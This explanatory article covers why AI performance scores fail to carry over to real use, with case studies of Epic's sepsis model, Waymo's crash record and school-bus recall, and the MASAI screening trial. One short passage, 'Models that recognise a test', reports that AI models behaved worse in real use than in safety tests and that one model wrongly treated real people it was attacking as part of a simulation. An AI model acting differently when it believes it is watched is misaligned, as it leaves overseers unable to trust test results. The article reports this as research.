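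*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) examines, for each of eight datasets, all the simple linear models whose accuracy is within 1% of the best one's. These models gave conflicting predictions for between 4% and 53% of people, depending on the dataset. In a dataset on violent reoffending, the share was 72.9% for African-Americans and 37.2% for white people.

These figures count a person even if only one model disagrees with the rest. If 99 of 100 good models would reject an applicant and one would accept, the applicant counts as a conflict, yet two models chosen at random would agree 98% of the time. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) recommends estimating this rate of agreement, called self-consistency, and concludes that worst-case figures may greatly overstate the problem. Requiring equal treatment of groups does not remove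 the problem, and *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2023) shows that such a requirement can even make it worse.

These decisions are arguably arbitrary because nobody can give the applicant a reason for the choice of random seed. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme compare unstable legal models to a Virginia judge who settled a child custody dispute by tossing a coin. The state's supreme court removed him from office, even though the custody question was hard and either answer might have been defensible.

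Human decisions vary too. The judges who heard the 500 appeal cases had disagreed in every one. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) compares physicians with 12 language models on difficult clinical choices. On a typical case, the physicians disagreed about as much as a group split 72 to 28, but a typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten on 82% of cases, even at a temperature of 1. A patient might well get more consistent advice from one model than from a series of doctors.

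This reply is a good answer to those who demand that machines never vary, but it does not justify leaving the variation unmeasured. An applicant rejected by one manager can try another employer, but if many employers use the same model, the same chance result of training can count against that applicant at all of them. Variation is also much easier to measure in a model than in a person. As Wang notes, people cannot completely forget their previous thoughts, so a judge cannot decide the same case afresh 20 times.

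### What fixed seeds and averaging can do

Fixing the seed makes a run repeatable, which helps an auditor investigate a complaint, but Hydari and Iqbal explain that this works only if the model, input and computing conditions also stay the same. Customers of an online service usually cannot control those conditions. Developers who run their own servers have more control, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode in a widely used open-source program. A fixed seed does not make a decision less arbitrary, though, because the applicant gets the same answer every time even if most other seeds would have given the opposite one.

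Averaging deals with more of the problem. A developer can train several models and combine their predictions, or run one model several times and take the majority answer. Voting reduces errors on cases the model usually gets right. If each run has an independent 5% chance of error, the majority of three runs is right 99.3% of the time. But on a case the model usually gets wrong, voting makes an error more likely. If each run is right only 40% of the time, the majority of three is right 35% of the time.

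Individual results can also vary widely when the average is stable. *ClinSeekAgent* (2026), which tests an agent that gathers evidence from patient records, reports that the overall score had a standard deviation of at most 0.4 points across repeated runs, but on one of its two benchmarks, 15% to 20% of questions received different scores across five runs.

Developers can send cases on which several models or runs disagree to a human reviewer. This would catch many of the applicants whose result depends on chance, but agreement is not evidence that an answer is right. In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026), a small model called Gemma 2 answered 200 medical questions, each asked in five prompt styles. On 77 of them, it chose the same wrong answer all five times.

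## Why do results from one dataset fail to carry over to another setting?

Repeating a test makes its score more precise, but the score still describes only the kind of cases in the test. If h is the system and D the distribution that the test cases come from, the score is an estimate of

R(h, D) = average of ℓ(h(x), u) over cases (x, u) drawn from D

where x is an input, u its correct label and ℓ the loss function. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system gets the same h that the developer tested, but its patients, scanners and record-keeping give it a different D. Engineers call a difference between the data used to build or test a system and the data it meets in use distribution shift. SMIRK's test images, for example, came from the same simulator as its training images, so its score on them is weak evidence about a real camera.

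### The same test in a different population

Suppose a test for a disease has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 90%, meaning it is positive for 90% of people who have the disease and negative for 90% of people who do not. At a specialist clinic where 20% of patients have the disease, 1,000 patients would include 200 who have it. The test would be positive for 180 of them and for 80 of the other 800, so 69% of positive results would be correct (180/260).

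In general screening, perhaps only 2% of people have the disease. The test is then positive for 18 of the 20 who are ill and 98 of the 980 who are not, and a positive result is right about 16% of the time (18/116). The share of positive results that are right is called the positive predictive value, or PPV:

PPV = sπ / (sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π))

where s is the sensitivity, c the specificity and π the share of people who have the disease.

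A buyer who knows the local value of π can redo this calculation, but only if s and c are the same in both places, and often they are not. Patients at a specialist clinic tend to have more advanced disease than people being screened, which makes it easier to detect. If sensitivity dropped to 70% in screening, the PPV would fall further, to 12.5%.

### A sepsis model that hundreds of hospitals used

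Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. More than half of US hospitals use software from Epic Systems, which in 2018 released a model that scores a patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic had developed and checked the model on 405,000 hospital encounters.

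Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis model on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals, who had 38,455 stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays (7%). Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63.

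With the alert threshold set at a score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis. Its sensitivity was 33% and its PPV was 12%, so staff would have to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. The benefit was smaller than these figures suggest, because doctors had already given most of the correctly flagged patients timely antibiotics. Only 183 had not received them promptly, about one for every 38 flagged stays.

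According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic disputed the study, arguing that the Michigan team had set the alert threshold too low, which produces more false alarms. This reply is weak because a lower threshold should also catch more cases, yet the model missed two thirds of them, and the AUC does not depend on the threshold. A later study in two Texas emergency departments also used a threshold of 6 and described it as Epic's recommendation. Epic also cited a sample of 11,500 patients in which use of the model was associated with 4% lower mortality among sepsis patients, but a claim of this kind needs a clinical trial to settle it.

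### Labels that stand in for the outcome

Much of the gap between the two AUCs comes from differences in how Epic and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis and when they counted it as starting. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. Epic also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, although hospitals wanted it to find the cases doctors overlook. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of US health authorities and excluded scores produced after a clinician had acted.

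Singh says that Epic's analysis was not wrong, because the two analyses defined the onset of sepsis differently. A larger dataset would not have removed the difference in results. With 405,000 encounters, the sampling error is tiny, but the performance score still measures agreement with the wrong label.

Poor labels are common outside medicine too. *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning* (Paleyes, Urma and Lawrence, 2022) describes programs that automatically label internet traffic by the application that produced it. For some applications, almost 100% of the labels can be wrong, so a model could match them perfectly and still be useless for identifying those applications.

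### Leakage

Leakage means that a test gives the system information it will not have in use. The simplest form is overlap between training and test data. If a hospital splits its X-rays at random, images of one patient can end up in both sets, and a network may score well by recognizing the patient's ribs instead of detecting disease. Ashmore and colleagues call for verification data that developers produce independently of the training data. The SMIRK team partly did this by keeping three pedestrian figures out of training.

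Timing can also leak information into a model's inputs. The first Epic model used antibiotic orders as an input, but a doctor who orders antibiotics usually already suspects an infection. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a second study, of 77,000 adults, nearly 5% of whom had sepsis. HealthITAnalytics reports that when the researchers used only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture, the model ranked patients correctly about 53% of the time, which is barely better than guessing. Jenna Wiens, who led the work, thinks the inputs may encode doctors' suspicions.

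*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found much the same in the Texas emergency departments. Over 145,885 visits, the median warning time was zero minutes. Within a six-hour window, the model's sensitivity was 14.7% and its positive predictive value was 7.6%. An alert that arrives when the patient already has sepsis gives staff no extra time, but a badly designed test can still count it as a success.

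### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in the available data without being a sign of the condition itself. Suppose a developer pools 1,000 chest X-rays from each of two hospitals. At hospital A, 30% of the patients have pneumonia, and at hospital B, 2% do. Each hospital prints its own mark in the corner of the image. A network that scored each image only by its mark, high for A and low for B, would have an AUC of 0.76.

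A randomly chosen patient with pneumonia comes from A with probability 300/320, or 0.94, and a randomly chosen patient without it comes from B with probability 980/1,680, or 0.58. In 55% of such pairs, the patient with pneumonia is at A and the other is at B, so the network ranks them correctly. In 43%, both come from the same hospital and have equal scores, which counts as half. The total is 0.76, although the network has learned nothing about pneumonia.

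Testing on held-back images from the same two hospitals would not expose the model's reliance on the marks, because those images carry the same marks. Scoring each hospital separately would reveal it, since the AUC at each is 0.5, as would testing at a third hospital. Cropping out the mark removes only the most obvious shortcut. The look of a portable scan can also predict illness, because staff use portable scanners for patients too ill to walk to the X-ray department.

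### Patients and measurements that differ between hospitals

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs in external tests of the first Epic model ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. At some hospitals, then, the model did as well as Epic had reported. Malcom, in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, reports that the model performed worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once. A patient with advanced cancer may have abnormal blood results every day, so these results are a weaker sign of sepsis in such patients.

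Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a different kind of model, a large set of decision trees, and each hospital can tune it on data from its own past patients. According to Epic figures reported in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. The team tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems and, for each system, chose the alert threshold that gave a sensitivity of 60%.

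| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before sepsis | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

Version 2 is clearly better than the original, which had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a PPV of 7% to 14% on the same patients. Version 2 also seems to depend less on what doctors already suspect. Its AUC fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when the team counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a common blood test for sepsis).

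The results differ so much between the four systems that none of them could safely have relied on another's. Michigan misses 40% of sepsis cases at a threshold of 14 and would have missed more at Emory's threshold of 37. MetroHealth has the highest AUC, but its alerts are right less often than Oregon's because sepsis is much rarer at MetroHealth. At Oregon's rate of sepsis, MetroHealth's sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of about 51%.

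Part of the variation probably comes from where patients develop sepsis. At Emory, 72% of sepsis cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan, and sepsis that begins later in a hospital stay is harder to predict. The timing of measurements matters too. Epic advises ignoring scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, and some hospitals get blood counts done faster than others. The study therefore left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count, who made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. Counting them as missed lowers the model's sensitivity at Michigan from 60% to about 42%.

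All four systems had first tuned the model on their own records, so the study provides no evidence about how the model performs at a hospital that uses it without tuning it.

### What drift detection can and cannot find

The data can also change at a single hospital after a system goes into use. Engineers call this drift, and the simplest way to look for it is to compare recent inputs with those from the original test. Within days, this comparison shows a sudden rise in missing blood tests or a batch of images from a new scanner, and it doesn't require knowing which patients turned out to be ill. SMIRK does something similar for individual images, checking whether each one is unlike its training data.

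Another method is to watch the outputs. The test with 90% sensitivity and specificity is positive for 26% of patients when 20% are ill, and for 11.6% when 2% are. If a is the share of positive results, and sensitivity and specificity have stayed the same, then

π = (a − (1 − c)) / (s + c − 1)

With a = 0.116, this gives (0.116 − 0.1)/0.8, or 2%. A hospital could therefore notice that the disease has become rarer and recalculate the PPV before any diagnosis is confirmed.

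The calculation fails if the link between signs and outcomes changes. Suppose the share of patients who are ill stays at 20%, but sensitivity falls to 50% and the rate of false alarms among healthy patients doubles to 20%. Out of 1,000 patients, the test is now positive for 100 who are ill and 160 who are not. The total is still 260, but the PPV has dropped from 69% to 38%. The inputs may also look the same. If an employer replaces its accounting software, experience with the old program stops predicting who will do the job well, but the CVs the employer receives are no different.

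A hospital can detect this kind of change only by using true outcomes, which accumulate slowly when a condition is rare. To have an 80% chance of noticing that sensitivity has fallen from 90% to 80%, it needs confirmed outcomes for about 86 people with the disease. That takes around 430 patients if 20% have the disease and 4,300 if 2% do. Outcomes are known within days for sepsis but may take years for a cancer that a scan missed, and everyone scanned in the meantime is exposed to the error.

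Some outcomes are never observed. If a screening system accepts 200 of 1,000 applicants and 160 of the 200 do well, the employer sees a success rate of 80%. The employer's records would be the same whether 50 or 500 of the 800 rejected applicants would have done well.

Drift detectors also raise false alarms. A detector that tests 100 input variables every week at the usual 5% significance level will flag about five of them even when nothing has changed. Many real changes are also harmless. An alarm is therefore a reason to collect and check some outcomes, and the absence of an alarm is only weak evidence that the system still works.

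### When the system's decisions change the data

When a warning system helps prevent the outcome it predicts, its correct alerts can look like false alarms. Suppose a sepsis model flags 100 patients who would all have developed sepsis, and early treatment prevents it in 40. The hospital's records will then show 60 correct alerts and 40 false ones. A model retrained on those records will underestimate how dangerous the warning signs are.

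The bias can also go the other way. Wong, Currey and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if the patient had organ failure and staff had taken a culture and given antibiotics. An alert can prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics. If the organ failure had another cause, the alert has helped produce a false sepsis label and is then scored as correct. Patients whose sepsis nobody treated do not count as cases, so missing them does not lower the model's measured performance.

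The team acknowledges that this may have inflated its results but gives two reasons to think the effect was small. The recorded rate of sepsis did not change significantly after version 2 arrived, and all four health systems had already been using alerts from the original. However, staff received only version 2's alerts during the study, while the original ran silently, so any effect of alerts on the labels would have favoured version 2 over the original.

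Running both versions silently would have avoided the problem, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. A hospital that has no such system yet can more easily calculate scores for a few months without showing them to anyone, then compare them with outcomes that the alerts could not have influenced. Once it switches the alerts on, it can make that comparison only by withholding some of them at random, which is hard to justify if it believes they save lives.

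### Models that recognise a test

General-purpose AI models add a further difficulty because they can often tell that they are being tested. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) reports that six models studied at OpenAI all did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic linked test recognition to a specific choice by its Claude Mythos 5.2 model in 43% of audit transcripts. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, found that an earlier Anthropic model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the real people it was attacking were part of a simulation. Even test cases copied exactly from real work may therefore give the wrong failure rate,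 because such a model's behaviour can depend on whether it treats the case as real and on what it infers the test is measuring.

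## What has driving on public roads shown about driverless cars?

Driverless cars that carry passengers on public roads are tested in the same conditions in which they are used, so nobody has to infer how they will perform on the street from results on a dataset. This kind of testing is still difficult because serious crashes are rare.

In 2013, US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the zero-failure bound to this rate and found that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than that. This would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

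Even a much better fleet could easily fail that test. If its death rate were 20% below the human rate, it would still cause 0.87 deaths per 100 million miles, and it would have only a 9% chance of driving 275 million miles without one. Showing that such a fleet is safer means counting deaths and comparing two rates. For 95% confidence, and an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real, the distance needed is

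n = λ₁ · ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁))²

where λ₀ is the human death rate per mile and λ₁ the fleet's. The answer is about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same 100 cars. Human drivers would cause about 124 deaths over that distance and the fleet about 99. The fleet's count would typically vary by about 10 through chance alone, which is why a gap of 25 takes so long to establish.

The distance needed to detect an improvement depends heavily on how much safer the cars are. Detecting a 5% lower death rate would take 215 billion miles. For a fleet with an 80% lower death rate, an exact calculation gives about 580 million miles, over which human drivers would cause about six deaths and the fleet about one. The formula gives 177 million miles, but it is unreliable when few deaths are expected. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so detecting a 20% lower rate of reported injuries would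 take 161 million miles.

### Waymo's record

The largest published record comes from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

Waymo built its human benchmark from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It counted only passenger vehicles and left out freeways, where its cars have driven little. Crash rates differ between parts of a city, so it weighted each area by how much its own cars drive there. It also counted crashed vehicles rather than crashes. A collision between two human drivers is one crash but two crashed vehicles, and the US rate is 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing Waymo's vehicles with the lower figure would make them look much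 worse than they are.

The table shows approximate counts, worked out from Waymo's published differences. The intervals treat the human rate as exactly known.

| Crashes with | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
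| An injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |

These differences are very large, and chance can't explain them. The improvement was smallest for rear-end collisions, where injury crashes fell by 48%, compared with 96% for collisions at junctions.

The data cannot yet show whether the cars reduce deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over this distance. Waymo includes fatal crashes in its most severe category, which contains three crashes, so at most three were fatal. If none was fatal, the 95% upper limit on the rate of fatal crashes would be about 1.1 per 100 million miles, almost exactly the national death rate. If all three were fatal, the best estimate of the rate would be about 1.1. Waymo reports no separate figure for deaths because it has driven too few miles. Fewer serious injuries probably mean fewer deaths, since high speed and drunkenness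 contribute to both, but a rare fault that kills could fail to show up over this distance.

### Is the comparison fair?

The percentage reductions depend strongly on the human benchmark. Waymo's rate of injury crashes is similar in San Francisco and Phoenix, at 0.67 and 0.56 per million miles. The human rates are 6.71 and 1.95, so the reduction is 90% in San Francisco and 71% in Phoenix. The benchmark is not adjusted for time of day, because the official mileage figures are annual averages. Human drivers crash more often late at night, so the benchmark is too low if Waymo does more of its driving at night than they do, and too high if it does less. Only a very large error of this kind would reverse the result. If the true human rate of serious crashes were half the benchmark, the reduction would still be 90%.

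Differences in reporting could also distort the comparison. The US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), requires Waymo to report any contact that causes injury or damage. Human drivers fail to report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for this. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. The figures for serious injuries and airbags aren't corrected in this way, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are.

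Waymo uses the police report to classify an injury as serious and marks the case as unknown if it can't obtain the report, so its count of three may be too low. Ten more cases would lower the reduction from 95% to 78%.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a US campaign group, objects that Waymo's total mileage is only about 0.004% of what Americans drive in a year. Waymo replies that the precision of a crash-rate comparison depends on the number of crashes and the size of the difference, not on the fleet's share of national driving. Waymo is right about the streets where it operates, but its mileage provides no evidence about driving in snow, which is rare in those cities, or about other companies' cars.

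The group also notes that Waymo's cars often travel empty, with nobody inside to injure. Waymo answers that it counts injuries to anyone in a crash, including pedestrians and people in other vehicles, and that airbags deploy whether or not a seat is occupied. The reduction in airbag crashes is as large as the reduction in injuries, so empty seats probably explain little of the reduction in injuries.

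Waymo's researchers do most of this analysis. Journals have reviewed their methods, and anyone can download the crash list and mileage and repeat the calculations, but the mileage comes from the company. A separate study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re looked at insurance claims over 25 million miles. It found 92% fewer injury claims for Waymo's cars than for human-driven cars in general, and 90% fewer than for recent human-driven models. The fact that Waymo's cars are newer therefore explains very little of the difference.

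The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers. This is right for estimating how driverless cars affect a city's roads as they are now, but a sober, attentive driver deciding whether to take a Waymo needs a comparison with drivers like themselves. Waymo has made such comparisons in simulation, but it cannot make them from crash records because nobody knows how many miles attentive drivers drive.

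### Old miles and new software

Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions. It argues that splitting them by version would leave too few for a useful comparison, and that recent versions account for most of the distance. But the zero-failure bound applies only to a system that stays the same. In October 2025, the fleet was driving about two million miles a week. At that rate, it would need more than two and a half years to drive 275 million miles on one version, and Waymo updates its software far more often.

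US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that change, a car that had stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was in the way and drive on while the stop arm was still out.

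Waymo's fleet had passed 100 million miles in July. If Waymo's account is right, the fault did not yet exist, so those miles could not have revealed it. When NHTSA opened its investigation that October, however, it judged that earlier incidents of the same kind were likely (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

### The school buses after the fix

Waymo's engineers found the cause in October and tested a correction, which the company installed on all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November. By then, the cars had received 12 citations for passing school buses. *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an NHTSA email (Topka, 2025), reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school. Waymo refused, and Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025)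 reports that the company believed its software fixes were sufficient.

The violations continued. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus that was picking up children, then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by US accident investigators, describes these events but does not yet give a probable cause. The mistake seems to differ from the one the recall addressed. A software correction can remove one cause of a failure while the complete system, including the people who assist it, still fails in the same way.

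The NTSB later added another Austin incident, from 25 March, to its investigation (Audacy, *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*). In November 2026, NHTSA opened a formal review of whether the recall had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents it identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). The review is not a finding that the fix was inadequate. Waymo says it has received no citations since March (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026).

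Waymo's recall report records no collisions from this fault, and the car in the January incident did not hit anyone. Such violations are not included in the table's crash counts, so the 95% reduction in serious crashes is consistent with the repeated failure around school buses. Even a crash during such a violation would barely change the average, because encounters with stopped school buses are a very small part of the fleet's driving.

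Human drivers also pass school buses illegally. Besides the Waymo car, five ordinary passenger vehicles passed the bus on 12 January. Waymo's safety board considered how often people do this before deciding on the recall, but the recall report gives no figures. A fair comparison would need the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus, for both human drivers and driverless cars. The same measure would show whether a fix works. Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters without a violation to establish with 95% confidence that a car fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters.

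### What simulation adds

Waiting for thousands of such encounters on real streets is slow, and each failure puts children at risk. Engineers can instead stage the situation on a test track or in a simulator and vary the details, such as the car's speed, the position of the bus and the moment when a child steps out. If fₛ is how often situation s occurs per mile, and qₛ is the chance that the car crashes when it does, the overall crash rate is

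rate = Σ fₛ · qₛ

Suppose a child runs out in front of a car once every 100,000 miles, and the car hits the child in 1 of every 1,000 such cases. That makes one collision per 100 million miles. Showing on the road that the rate is no higher would take about 300 million miles without such a collision, but in a simulator it takes about 3,000 runs in which a child runs out and the car doesn't hit them.

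This saving depends on knowing how often each situation occurs, which still requires data from real roads. The list of situations must also be complete, because a situation that nobody thought of adds nothing to the calculated rate. And the simulated cases must turn out as they would in reality.

Engineers can check a simulator by running the same manoeuvre in it and on a track, then comparing when the sensors detect a dummy pedestrian, when the car brakes and where it stops. They should use runs that played no part in adjusting the simulator, just as developers hold back test data. If the real car stops one metre closer to the dummy than the simulated one, every simulated stop with less than a metre to spare should count as a collision. Agreement on a dry track in daylight is weak evidence that the simulator is accurate for rain at night.

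The behaviour of other people is probably the hardest part to reproduce in simulation. Engineers often replay recorded traffic, but if the new software brakes earlier than the car in the recording did, the recorded driver behind it will not react. A simulated driver can react, but then someone has to show that real drivers react the same way.

Waymo's cars have driven too few miles to study deaths from road data alone, so the company used simulation. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the cars avoid many mistakes that people make, but it provides no evidence about crashes that only a driverless car would cause, because the sample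 included only human crashes.

### What regulators ask for

In June 2026, the UN forum that sets international vehicle standards adopted its first rules for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists the main requirements. A manufacturer must have an audited system for managing safety throughout the product's life. It must demonstrate safety through simulation, track tests and trials on real roads, and show that its simulators are credible. The cars must record safety data, and the manufacturer must monitor and report how they perform after release.

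The manufacturer sets all this out in a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, which an authority or designated assessor reviews. According to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on these elements than on strict test methods with pass/fail criteria. They therefore do not require a set number of miles. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) adds that the car must obey traffic laws, so passing a stopped school bus would be a breach even if nobody was hurt.

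The car must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful" human driver. This standard is stricter than Waymo's benchmark, which also includes incompetent and careless drivers, but it is less definite. A British proposal for the accompanying guidance, summarised in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), would have manufacturers explain how they determined this level of safety and let them use different methods. Two companies could then meet the same requirement using different definitions of a competent and careful driver.

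The rules exist in two versions with different legal effects. Countries that apply the first, including EU members and Japan, will recognise one another's approvals, so a car approved in one can be sold in the rest. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* quotes a UN official who expects this version to take effect in January 2027. The European Union already has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, which include criteria for judging simulator results.

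The United States voted for the second version, which takes effect in a country only once that country writes it into its own law. According to Inside Global Tech, the United States had no federal rule on the safety of automated driving in force in May 2026. Federal regulators get their evidence mainly after release, from compulsory crash reports and investigations of suspected defects. Crash reports would not have revealed the school-bus problem, because there was no crash. NHTSA opened its investigation after seeing a news report about the incident in Atlanta.

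## What do clinical trials show that test sets do not?

A driverless car acts on its own, so its crash record measures the system directly. Most medical software gives its output to a doctor or a patient, who may follow it, ignore it or misunderstand it. A test set can show how often the output is right, but not whether patients do better with the software than without it.

### From old images to patient outcomes

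Breast screening has evidence from every step between a test set and a full trial. In most European programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram, and the clinic recalls women with suspicious findings for further examination.

The cheapest kind of study runs software on old images whose outcomes are already known. *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (Lång, Hofvind and colleagues, 2021) tested software on the earlier mammograms of 429 Swedish women whose cancers were found between screenings. In 83 cases (19%), the software gave the highest risk score and marked the right place, and radiologists could see at least slight signs in hindsight. A retrospective study like this can show that software recognises disease in a particular set of images, and it can quickly rule out poor products. But we can't conclude that using the software would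 have caught 19% of these cancers, because nobody knows whether a radiologist who saw the mark would have recalled the woman.

The next step is to run the system silently on current patients, hiding its output from the staff who treat them. A screening service in Birmingham did this for eight months, according to *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting* (2024). Its radiologists recalled 416 women, 78 of whom had cancer, and the service could check which of them the software would have recalled. Silent running shows whether a system works with local patients and equipment. But a woman flagged only by the software usually gets no biopsy, so it may take years to learn whether the flag was a false alarm.

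In a prospective accuracy study, clinicians follow up the cases that the software flags. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes one such study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which software read each mammogram alongside two radiologists who could not see its results. Mammograms that the software scored above a set threshold went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had selected them. This design can show how many extra cancers the software finds in the same women, but not whether finding them helped, because there is no group of women screened without it.

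A randomised trial provides a comparison group. Chance decides who gets the new procedure, so the groups should be alike even in ways nobody has measured. Any later difference between them that is too large to be luck comes from the procedure.

### The MASAI trial

MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) was the first randomised trial of AI in breast screening. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that 106,106 women attended screening at four sites in south-west Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022, and only 172 opted out. After each mammogram, the hospital's image archive randomly assigned it to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. The women did not know which group they were in, but the radiologists did.

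The software, Transpara 1.7, scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, about 7% of the total. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, which radiologists were supposed to look at only after reading the image themselves. A radiologist always made the final decision. Radiologists were told to recall the women with the highest 1% of scores unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, but they recalled only 39% of them.

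Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. The results concern interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect but doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. The table's interval cancer counts come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

| | With AI | Standard reading |
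|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists using AI did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. Most of the extra cancers were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Radiologists found fewer invasive lobular cancers in the AI group (31) than in the other group (40), but this could be chance.

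These results depend on the whole procedure, not only the software. Hernström and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which one radiologist plus AI found only 4–5% more cancers than two radiologists. They suggest that MASAI's larger gain may come from different software or from showing radiologists the scores as they read. The gain also grew during the trial, from 20% in the first 80,000 women to 29% overall, perhaps because the radiologists learned to work with the scores. Testing the software on stored images could not have revealed either effect.

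### Why interval cancers matter

Finding more cancers doesn't always help patients. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused symptoms, and a woman who has one gains nothing from surgery. medwireNews (2023) reports that commentators on MASAI's early results raised this problem, known as overdiagnosis. A detection rate can't show how much overdiagnosis there is, because harmless and deadly cancers count equally towards it.

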